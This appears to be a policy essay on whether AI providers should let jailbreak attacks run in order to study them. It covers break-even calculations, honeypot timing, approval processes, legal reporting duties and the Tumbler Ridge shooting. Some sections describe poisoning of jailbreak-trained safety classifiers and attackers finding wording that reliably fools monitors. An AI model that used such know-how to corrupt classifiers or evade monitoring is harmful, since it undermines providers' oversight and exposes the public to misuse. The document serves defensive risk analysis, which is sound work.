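Once attackers know that a provider learns from their prompts, they can try to corrupt what it learns. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on the method Peng and colleagues proposed. An attacker who controlled 18 of 900 collected jailbreaks could corrupt about 1% of the training data.

In some tests, that was enough to make the retrained classifier block every harmless question written in a particular format, which a competitor might want. In others, the classifier missed up to 96% of harmful requests that the attacker had prepared to exploit the corruption, a result a criminal might want.

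Two defences helped. A model that screened the collected jailbreaks caught about 90% of the corrupted ones and wrongly rejected about 4% of the others. In another test, the researchers generated the variants with a model trained to resist manipulation, and false positives on law questions fell from 98% to zero. But they used fixed attacks and expect attackers who adapt to do better.

Permissive monitoring is particularly exposed to this problem because its examples come from people the provider already distrusts. Using very few examples makes the problem worse because each one shapes more of the training data. A provider should prefer five examples from unrelated accounts to five from one account, and limit how many it accepts from any group of linked accounts.

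Using attackers' prompts only to work out the technique can also reduce their influence. Sangfor's system does this for new jailbreaks by deriving rewriting rules from the examples and applying them to requests from the company's own collection. Sangfor also requires a person to confirm each threat before retraining starts, partly to make the system harder to poison.

Testing for false positives can reveal the damage, but an overall average may hide it. When Huang and colleagues targeted individual subjects, the corrupted classifiers blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 4.7% on others. The provider should therefore test each subject and format separately and keep the previous classifier in case it has to switch back.

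### Narrow fixes and slow deployment

A fix can stop the observed attack and leave similar ones working. After Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic fixed it with a single filter aimed at one technique, according to Tom's Hardware. The filter's success rate of over 99% therefore doesn't measure how well Fable resists other techniques.

Some jailbreaks expose a weakness that no filter can repair. CyberScoop reports that US and UK government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic redesigned its whole system of safeguards instead of patching it. In its May 2025 plan, Anthropic expected such redesigns to take weeks to months. Collecting more examples of the same attack would do little to speed up that work.

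Providers can also overestimate how well a fix works if they test it only on model-generated attacks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a classifier can overfit to such tests, and recommend that people regularly attack the system as well.

Even a good fix protects nobody until the provider deploys it. The published times are hard to compare because they start and end at different points:

| Case | Time | What it covers |
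|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's May 2025 test | About 1.5 to 2.7 hours | Training and evaluation; deployment could add days |
| Anthropic's May 2025 plan | Often 1 to 10 days | Fixes that only require adjusting the classifiers |
| Flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Within one business day | From the testers' report to the fix |
| Sangfor's new threats | 16 to 24 hours | From confirming the threat to a retrained classifier, before release review |
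| Claude Fable 5 | 18 days | From the US government's restrictions to their removal |

The OpenAI case involved ordinary software flaws that government testers combined with a way of hijacking the agent, so it may not show how fast the company can retrain a classifier. In the Fable case, CNAS says officials restricted access after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Their order barred foreign nationals from using Fable, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. A government centre reviewed the new safeguards before officials lifted the restrictions.

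In Anthropic's test, training and evaluation took less than three hours, while deployment could take days. When deployment is the slowest step, a provider that wants to shorten attacks should speed up its release process before collecting more examples. It can also suspend the accounts using the technique until the fix is released.

Some providers may not act promptly on the examples they already have. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but set their own timelines and don't guarantee to act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long each company takes to fix reported jailbreaks.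 Without such figures, outsiders can't check a provider's claim that letting attacks run helps it fix jailbreaks sooner.

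## Weighing the intelligence against the harm released

A provider that can fix its classifier using one blocked example usually gains little by letting an attack run. But letting an attack run might sometimes reveal something that blocking it would hide. The provider then has to judge whether that knowledge would prevent more harm than the attack causes.

### A break-even test

The answer depends on six quantities:

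- q, the extra chance that letting the session run reveals a technique that withheld output would not;
- T, the number of days by which a fix for that technique comes sooner;
- r, the number of successful misuses of the technique per day;
- e, the share of those misuses that the fix stops;
- H, the harm of each misuse;
- h, the harm of the released session.

Letting the session run pays only if:

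q × T × r × e × H > h

The numbers in this example are invented. If discovering a technique brings the fix 5 days sooner, and the technique leads to 40 misuses a day, of which the fix stops 95%, then the discovery prevents 5 × 40 × 0.95 = 190 misuses. If releasing a session has a 2% chance of leading to that discovery, it prevents 3.8 misuses on average. If each misuse does as much harm as the released session (H = h), the expected harm prevented is 3.8 times the harm released, so releasing the session reduces harm overall.

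If withheld output already supplies most of the knowledge, q might be only 0.002. The gain then falls to 0.38 times the cost, and release fails. The break-even value of q is 1 in 190, or about 0.5%. Other changes to the example matter too:

| Change to the first example | Gain as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.8 |
| q is 0.002 instead of 0.02 | 0.38 |
| The fix comes 1 day sooner instead of 5 | 0.76 |
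| 10 misuses a day instead of 40 | 0.95 |
| The fix stops half the misuses instead of 95% | 2.0 |
| The released session does ten times the harm of a typical misuse | 0.38 |

T is easy to overestimate because the provider might have found the same technique anyway through a bounty, a log search or an automated attacker. If one of these would have found it two days later, T is two days, even if the repair itself takes a week.

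The test also assumes that the provider deploys any fix it already has. An investigator may want to delay a fix to avoid alerting the attacker, but the delay also lets everyone else keep using the technique. If the technique also leads to 40 misuses a day and the fix would stop 95% of them, each day's delay allows 38 misuses that the fix would have prevented. The net gain from release in the first example is only 2.8, so a two-hour delay more than cancels it.

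### Estimating the chance of learning something new

A provider can estimate q from attacks it missed, because its logs contain those sessions in full. One analyst reads each session up to the first harmful answer and writes down the technique. A second analyst reads the rest and checks whether it reveals another technique. If the second analyst finds one in 2 sessions out of 100, q is about 2%.

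With so few discoveries, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.2% to 7%. In the first example, the gain could then be anywhere from half to 13 times the harm released, so the same evidence could justify either decision. The missed attackers may also be more skilled than the ones the classifier blocks.

Releasing sessions is a harmful way to get a better estimate of q. By the rule of three, the provider would have to release about 570 sessions and learn nothing new from them before it could be 95% confident that q was below break-even. It would have to accept the harm from all of those sessions just to establish that release wasn't worthwhile.

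### Estimating the harm of one session

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does. To estimate the chance of success, it splits an attack into stages, such as getting information, acquiring materials and delivering the weapon, and multiplies the chances of completing each one.

This method can make h too low if an attacker has several ways to complete a stage. With three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. An analyst who considers only one route will use 20% and underestimate the harm by more than half.

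The provider should count only the harm that its answer adds to what the attacker could already do. Anthropic's draft severity scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would get the lowest rating because every scanner detects it. The provider therefore needs to update h as public tools improve.

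A jailbreak can also harm people the attacker isn't targeting. The minor bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for more than two weeks, which affected every customer who used them.

### Attacks that need many answers

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a provider can prevent catastrophic misuse with a fairly unreliable monitor. He assumed that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need a lot of help. If the project takes 100 queries and the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each one, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of finishing before he is caught.

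The provider then has to stop the attacker. In Greenblatt's plan, people review the most suspicious queries, and the provider permanently bans anyone caught and reports them to the FBI. Users have to prove their identity, for example with a passport, so a banned user can't easily open another account. Greenblatt also suggests pausing accounts that are waiting for review, which is the opposite of delayed enforcement.

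Delaying the ban after detection undermines this protection. An attacker who sends ten queries a day and is watched for ten days gets 100 more answers, the full number that Greenblatt assumes is dangerous. Even an attacker caught on his first query could therefore get that many.

Shorter delays are also costly. If the attacker can send k more queries after the monitor catches him, he finishes unless it catches him within the first 100 − k. His chance of finishing is therefore 0.95 raised to the power 100 − k:

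| Delay before the ban | Extra answers | Chance that the attacker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 10 | 1.0% |
| 3 days | 30 | 2.8% |
| 5 days | 50 | 7.7% |
| 7 days | 70 | 21% |
| 10 days | 100 | 100% |

A one-day delay adds little risk in this example, but a week makes the attacker about 36 times as likely to finish.

The calculation assumes that the monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each query. In practice, an attacker who finds wording that fools the monitor once may be able to fool it every time. If one attacker in ten has such wording, at least 10% of attackers will finish. Greenblatt recommends using several different monitors and expects attackers won't be able to practise against them without getting banned, but a provider that watches without banning lets them practise.

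The number of attackers matters as well. If 200 people each have a 0.6% chance of finishing, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. Greenblatt therefore suggests a limit for the whole service. If more than three FBI investigations into suspected bioweapon projects are open at once, the provider should shut down access to the biology model or make its monitoring much more reliable.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a related way to estimate how much safeguards help. In their model, a novice's chance of success rises with the time he spends on a project. Safeguards make him spend extra time getting around them, and fewer people are willing to spend that long. If he needs r answers, can use Q answers a day and loses E(r) days to the safeguards, then:

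chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

An attacker who needs 100 answers and can use 10 a day takes 10 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards takes another 30 days, he needs 40 days to reach the same chance of success. He spends some of those 30 days opening new accounts after bans. A provider that leaves his account open saves him that time, so a risk estimate that assumes prompt bans will be too low.

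Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to respond when risk is rising towards its limit. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. They stress that the parameters are highly uncertain, and that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The month also includes the time to fix the problem, so a provider that watches attacks for three weeks has one week left to fix it.

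### Attacks that need only a few answers

Greenblatt thinks cybercrime is different from biological weapons. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so he expected AI to cause harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He suggests that letting through no more than 100,000 cybercrime queries might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, which implies an average of about $1,000 in damage per query. By contrast, even a few hundred answers about biological weapons could be unacceptable.

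On these figures, a provider could watch a cybercriminal for a few days and allow only modest harm. But Greenblatt assumed that models wouldn't be far better than human hackers, and newer models make the average less useful. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

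The ability of AI models to write exploits improved suddenly. In a test by Carlini and colleagues based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. A provider that counts queries would record an overnight search for flaws as one request, even though that search could do more damage than thousands of requests to an older model.

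AI agents cause the same problem because they can carry out attacks as well as give advice, as Fortune (2025) reported of that year's espionage campaign. A provider should count an agent's actions and the systems it reaches as well as the user's messages.

Biological projects may also need fewer answers than Greenblatt assumed. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that a non-expert might quickly get a good plan and then carry it out without the model. Greenblatt considered whether between 1 and 30 exceptionally good answers could be enough, although he thought such answers probably wouldn't help much. With a 5% chance of catching each query, the monitor would catch 79% of 30-query projects, 40% of 10-query projects and 5% of single-query ones, so the provider has to block the first answer if a few are enough.

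An investigator would learn a great deal from seeing where an attacker gets stuck in a long project, but that is often when answering him is most dangerous, because the answer might get him past the problem. Anthropic explains that a website can't help someone who gets stuck in a complex process, while an advanced model could offer immediate help and practical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. The provider can keep a record of the attacker's question and refuse to answer it.

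### Why averages mislead

The break-even test uses average harm, which a rare catastrophe can dominate. In an invented example, a typical released session does $1,000 of damage, but one in 100,000 contributes to a disaster that costs $10 billion. The disaster adds $100,000 to the expected harm per session, making the average about 100 times the typical figure.

The provider probably won't see this in its records. After 10,000 releases, there is still about a 90% chance that no disaster has happened, in which case the records will show an average of $1,000. The provider might take this as proof that its policy is safe and release more.

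For biological and similar weapons, nobody has a reliable figure to put into the test. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said it couldn't yet make confident estimates of the chance of catastrophe or the expected damage. It focused instead on putting major obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks.

Releasing a session might also help prevent a catastrophe by leading to a better fix, but this expected benefit is small because successful misuse of this kind is very rare. If a technique leads to one successful misuse every 100 days, a fix that comes 5 days sooner and stops 95% of misuse prevents an average of 0.0475 misuses. Even if the released session were certain to reveal the technique, release would fail the test unless a typical misuse did more than 21 times the harm of the released session.

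This result doesn't require an estimate of the harm. Whenever H equals h, release can prevent more harm than it causes only if T × r × e is greater than 1, meaning that the earlier fix prevents more than one misuse. This condition is easiest to meet for common, minor abuse and hardest for rare catastrophes.

Even where release is beneficial on average, a catastrophe can't be made up for later the way small losses can. A company that loses money on one released payment can recover it on the next thousand, which is why Stripe's fraud teams can set a monthly loss budget. But improving a classifier afterwards does not help the people killed by a biological weapon.

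### What a provider should never release

Some requests should stay blocked however useful the session might be:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** Successful misuse is too rare for an earlier fix to prevent much of it, and the damage has no limit.
- **Sexual material involving children.** The provider would be producing the abuse material it wants to prevent.
- **Attacks on physical systems.** Interference with power, water, transport or medical devices can kill people before anyone reviews the log.
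- **Self-spreading or destructive malware.** Once it is loose, even the attacker may not be able to stop it.
- **Software flaws that only the strongest models can find.** The attacker can't get this help elsewhere, and one answer may be enough.
- **Attacks on a particular person or organisation.** The provider knows who is in danger and should protect them.

Anthropic already blocks a wider range of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5. It uses classifiers meant to block all help with malware, hiding attacks from security software and stealing data, because these activities help attackers much more than defenders. The classifiers are also meant to block penetration testing, which honest professionals do every day, until Anthropic can better check who is asking.

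In biology, Anthropic blocks dual-use requests to Fable 5 as well as clearly harmful ones. As a result, some legitimate researchers get help only from a weaker model, but Anthropic doesn't have to guess which dual-use requests are safe to let through as an experiment.

The subject of a request isn't enough to show that a session is safe to release, because someone could try a universal jailbreak on something mild and later use the same prompt to get an answer about weapons. The provider should therefore keep every classifier for the excluded subjects on during any release. It should also test the jailbreak on those subjects in private, and end the release immediately if it works on any of them.

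### When the harm outweighs what is left to learn

The provider still has to decide when to end a session that qualifies. *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for an intruder who moves between honeypots and real computers. The defender learns about the intruder while he is in the honeypots, suffers damage while he is in the real computers, and can eject him at any time.

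While the intruder is in a honeypot, the defender should let him stay until there is nothing left to learn. In a real computer, the defender should throw him out once the value of what is left to learn falls below a threshold. In the simplest case, where running the honeypots costs nothing, the threshold is:

threshold = days spent in each computer × damage per day ÷ share of computers that are honeypots

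If the intruder spends one day in each computer, does 2 units of damage a day and finds honeypots half the time, the threshold is 4 units, so the defender should let him continue only while more than that is left to learn.

The defender should also never wait if the damage is high enough. In the same example, if the defender learns 10 units from a day in a honeypot, and the attacker would do 10 or more units of damage a day in the real computers, the defender should eject the attacker immediately, however much remains to learn. This result from Pawlick and colleagues resembles the list of excluded subjects.

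An AI provider can use withheld answers and simulated tools as honeypots, and safely study attacks on them for as long as it likes. Giving an attacker real answers is like letting an intruder use real computers, so the provider has to justify every answer it releases.

The provider also tends to learn less from each extra day of watching. *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2019) includes this pattern in its calculations. In another invented example, what the provider learns is worth 8 units on the first day and half as much each day as the day before, while the attacker does 3 units of harm a day. The first two days are worthwhile because 8 and 4 are both more than 3. On the third day, the provider would learn only 2 units' worth and the attacker would still do 3 units of harm, so the provider should stop after the second.

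An investigator who looks only at the running total could easily miss this. After three days the provider has gained 14 units and lost 9, so the operation still looks like a success, although the third day reduced the net gain.

### The written approval

A provider should release a session only after someone has approved it in writing. A written approval also prevents staff from describing a missed attack afterwards as a deliberate observation. It might look like this for an invented network that writes fake reviews:

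| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn how the group changes its prompts after a partial block, which neither old logs nor withheld answers have shown |
| Limit | Three accounts and 200 reviews in total, with no other harmful requests |
| Deadline | 72 hours after approval, when the system closes the accounts automatically |
| Stopping conditions | An excluded subject, an identifiable victim, use of the jailbreak by anyone outside the group, or a full day without new information |
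| Independent reviewer | A named member of the risk team who does not report to the head of the investigation |

The purpose should be a question that the session can answer, such as how the group changes its prompts. A purpose like "learn more about the group" would justify watching forever. The investigators should stop as soon as they have their answer, even if the deadline is two days away.

The approval should include low and high estimates for each of the six quantities. The reviewer should use the pessimistic ones, such as a low q and a high h. If q could be anywhere between 0.2% and 7%, the reviewer should use 0.2%, and the first example then fails. This will block some worthwhile releases, but the people a mistake would harm had no say in the decision.

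The limit should cover the whole company. Ten teams could each get approval for 200 fake reviews without noticing that they had released 2,000 between them. A shared total would prevent this. A rule like Greenblatt's could also suspend all releases if several serious investigations are open at once.

The reviewer needs the power to close the accounts without asking the investigators, and someone has to be on duty whenever a session is running. Under Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, the Responsible Scaling Officer has 30 days to investigate and correct changes that might weaken the company's safeguards. Thirty days may be reasonable for a gradual change in the jailbreak market, but a session that is allowed to run could do its damage in an hour. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start deploying protections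 as soon as it confirms the severity.

After the accounts close, the reviewer should compare the estimates with the results. If investigators predicted a 10% chance of discovering a new technique per release and 40 releases have produced none, they were probably too optimistic, because there would be only about a 1.5% chance of that result if their estimate were correct. The reviewer should lower that estimate before considering another request.

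### The case for some release

The best argument for release is that an immediate ban gives the attacker useful information. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) summarises a 2017 analysis by Horák and colleagues, who argue that an intruder removed immediately may come back undetected and better informed. Letting the intruder stay for a while could therefore reduce total damage, especially if the defender can keep them busy with useless information.

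Letting an attack run is most attractive when the session is nearly harmless but the technique could be dangerous elsewhere. For example, an attacker might test a new jailbreak by asking for an insulting poem. If a later misuse would do 100 times the harm of the poem, a q of only 0.002 gives a gain 38 times the harm released. Refusing the poem would protect almost nobody, and the attacker's next few messages might show how he adapts the jailbreak to other requests.

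A provider that never releases anything may also become too cautious without realising it, especially about the low-risk security questions that are the best candidates for random release.

### The case for no release

The argument against release is that the provider may be able to learn much of the same information from the attacker's prompt alone. In the example of the insulting poem, the provider could probably discover the danger by privately testing the prompt on other subjects, without seeing the attacker's next messages. The more a provider can learn this way, the closer q gets to zero.

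Horák and colleagues' argument also supports real answers less than it seems to. In their analysis, the defender ideally gives the intruder worthless information, which is closer to a decoy answer. A provider that gives an attacker real help accepts a harm that their defender tries to avoid.

Providers can also learn from attacks that they disrupt, as Anthropic did with the operations in its September 2026 report.

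The people who run the test also have an interest in the result, because investigators want to solve the case and their employer gains a better product, while strangers bear most of the harm. A small change in a guess about q can turn a refusal into an approval, and nobody outside the company will see the calculation, so a simple ban on releases is harder to manipulate.

The case against release is stronger for nearly all serious misuse, because the provider can learn most of the same things safely and can't reliably limit the damage. Release is defensible for common, low-harm abuse when staff have studied withheld output and old logs and still have a specific question. A provider that can't name that question, or can't keep someone on duty to end the session, should block the request.

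## Legal duties, privacy and what users are told

A written approval for a release helps protect the public, but it also proves that the provider knew what it was allowing. If the attack hurts someone, the provider has to defend its decision to let the attack run, whereas a provider that missed the attack can argue that its safeguards were reasonable but failed.

The main EU and US laws on AI incidents don't mention permissive monitoring, so lawyers must infer its legal status from rules written for other purposes. Some of those rules are settled, but how they apply to a chatbot is often debatable.

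### What knowledge changes

US federal law on child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of a legal duty that depends on what a company knows. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires an online company to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. Companies don't have to scan their users' content, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. Once a company's analyst has seen such material, the company must therefore report it, though it would have had nothing to report if nobody had looked.

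The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) made this duty stricter. It added child sex trafficking and enticement of children to what companies must report, and extended the time they must preserve the reported material from 90 days to a year. It also raised the maximum fine for a company with at least 100 million monthly users from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure to report, and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones.

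The reporting duty has no exception for a company that wants to study the offender. A provider could report a user and still leave the account open, but if the model then produced abuse images for that user, the provider might itself be committing a crime.

For other kinds of harm, US law is less settled. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub by letting Islamic State use their services. The companies had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and failing to remove the group didn't amount to knowing and substantial help with the attack.

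A provider that singles out one account and lets its model keep helping is in a weaker legal position. A victim's lawyer could argue that the provider knew about the attacker, supplied the malware and could have stopped him. The provider could reply that it wanted the attack to fail. That might defeat a claim that it aided a crime, but it would be less effective against a negligence claim, which depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. Both sides could use the written approval as evidence, the provider to show that it weighed the danger and the victim to show that the provider foresaw it.

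These rules could encourage a company to monitor less, since it can't be blamed for ignoring what it never saw. Newer AI laws partly correct this by requiring companies to look for incidents.

### Reporting incidents in the EU

The European Union's *AI Act* requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

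- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way to meet the Act's safety duties. Companies that sign the code agree to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). They also agree to deadlines, the shortest of which the law firm BCLP describes in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

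| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

After the first report, the company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

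Under these rules, letting a jailbreak run isn't an incident in itself, so the company has nothing to report if nobody gets hurt. But if the attacker uses the model's answers to shut down a power grid, a company that was watching him will know about its model's involvement almost at once, so its two days to report will start sooner than they would for a company that hadn't noticed him.

The incident report has to cover the chain of events and the root cause. If the company chose to let the attack run, an honest report would therefore have to include that decision. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law-firm network act legal, explains that the Commission says reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator could still ask why the company allowed the attack.

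The EU AI Act's research exemption is unlikely to cover permissive monitoring, which studies attackers on a model that is already on the market. The exemption covers models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. A company could use the exemption to test jailbreaks on an unreleased model, but that wouldn't show it what real attackers do.

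### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with much larger disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

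A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But misuse by a customer counts as a critical safety incident only if it has already caused harm, so a company watching someone who is still planning an attack would usually have no duty to report them under this law.

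SB 53 makes one exception for testing. A model deceiving its developer can count as a critical safety incident, but not during an evaluation designed to provoke the deception. This exception wouldn't cover a company that lets real customers misuse its model.

SB 53 probably restricts permissive monitoring more through its rules on what companies promise. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They also can't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company promised to block requests about biological weapons in real time and then quietly let a few through to study them, it could break both rules even if nobody got hurt. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

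The law also protects employees who work on these risks. If managers told an analyst to leave a suspected weapon-maker's account open, and she had reasonable cause to believe that this created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the company couldn't lawfully punish her for telling the attorney general.

### Keeping and reading flagged conversations

Monitoring depends on logs, which companies keep for very different periods. Under its 2025 policies, Anthropic could keep conversations it had flagged as violations for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI normally kept its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It also removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, unless it needed them for security or legal reasons. Google kept prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days to monitor abuse. If human reviewers had seen a Gemini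 app conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, separately from the user's account.

All three companies let authorised staff read some of this material, and OpenAI and Google also used outside contractors. How long a company keeps logs matters for investigations, because a 30-day log would not cover a weapons project that takes three months. A company with short retention might be tempted to leave an attacker's account open to replace the evidence it had deleted. Preserving the logs of flagged accounts is safer.

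In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what data a company can keep, but sets no fixed period for security logs. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" must show that it needs the data and that the user's rights don't outweigh those interests. Network security counts as such an interest, but only for data that is strictly necessary and proportionate. A company could therefore much more easily justify keeping a suspected attacker's conversations for an investigation than keeping everyone's for years in case an unknown jailbreak turned up.

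The same test is a problem for permissive monitoring because it is hard to argue that a provider needed to collect two more weeks of conversation if it could have learned as much from a withheld answer. The objection is strongest when the account might belong to an innocent person, whose messages could include medical or family matters. Courts haven't settled how the test applies to letting jailbreaks run, but a provider that has already studied its old logs and the answers it withheld will find the test easier to pass.

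The GDPR also lets people ask for a copy of their data, and a company normally has a month to respond. A suspected attacker could use such a request to find out whether the company is monitoring them. The company may be able to withhold details that would harm other people if disclosed, and some national laws add exceptions for criminal investigations. It should decide how to handle these requests before it starts a long observation.

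Sharing data with other companies raises further difficulties because the GDPR restricts private lists of people linked to crimes. A provider can avoid most of these difficulties by sharing the jailbreak technique without names, account details or conversations. If a rival needs an identifier to find the same attacker, the provider should share as little as possible and record its reason for sharing.

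### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They judged that it broke the company's rules, but they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before it would contact the police.

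After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used ChatGPT despite the ban, through a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI then gave that account to the police.

OpenAI closed the account it had found, so the case isn't an example of permissive monitoring. It shows that a ban can stop a company from seeing what a dangerous person is doing without making anyone else safer. If OpenAI had left the first account open and watched it, analysts might have seen clearer plans, but ChatGPT might also have kept helping her. OpenAI could report her to the police whether it closed the account or left it open.

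People still dispute why OpenAI stayed silent. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some employees believed the messages showed a risk of real violence and urged the company to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits claim OpenAI's global affairs team blocked the warning, and that OpenAI denies this.

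On 21 September, the province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. A court would have to decide whether the allegations are true.

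#### What OpenAI changed

By late February, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. It can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

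O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have started it before the shooting. A company that loosens its criteria should apply the new ones to old bans as well as new cases. Otherwise its records may include a dangerous person whom it would report if it found the same messages today.

#### What Canadian officials changed

Giansante argues that Canada had no clear law requiring OpenAI to warn anyone, although banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report some threats. After meeting OpenAI in February, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that all options for regulating chatbots were under consideration, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026).

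In June the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which covers chatbots. Companies would have to tell a new regulator how often they notified police about a risk of death or serious injury, and what criteria, "if any", they use to decide when to do so. The bill wouldn't directly require them to notify police. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, says in *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms* that the regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police.

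Another part of the bill would restrict permissive monitoring directly. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. A company covered by the bill couldn't let the chatbot carry on to see what the user said next. This rule would apply only when the user expresses the intention in the chat, so it wouldn't cover someone who uses a jailbreak to hide it.

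The Safe Social Media Act isn't law yet. In early December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had said in September that Parliament would address AI safety, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. It wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or a separate law, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

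### When watching creates a duty to warn

In most common-law countries, including the United States and most of Canada, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from harm by someone else. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them.

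It is unsettled whether a similar duty applies to an AI provider. An analyst who reads someone's messages every day, knows the name of the intended victim and can decide what the model says next is much closer to the therapist's position than a company that knows little about the user beyond a classifier score. The argument for a duty to warn therefore gets stronger with each day that the company deliberately observes the user.

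The best argument against a broad duty to report is that most alarming conversations don't lead to violence. Suppose reviewers find 5,000 users a year who might be dangerous, and one in 1,000 of them will attack someone. If the company reports them all, the police will hear about five attackers and 4,995 other people. Some will be novelists, and others will be distressed people who needed help and may now be afraid to ask for it. A critic of the Canadian bill warns in an Epoch Times opinion piece that penalties give companies an incentive to be too cautious.

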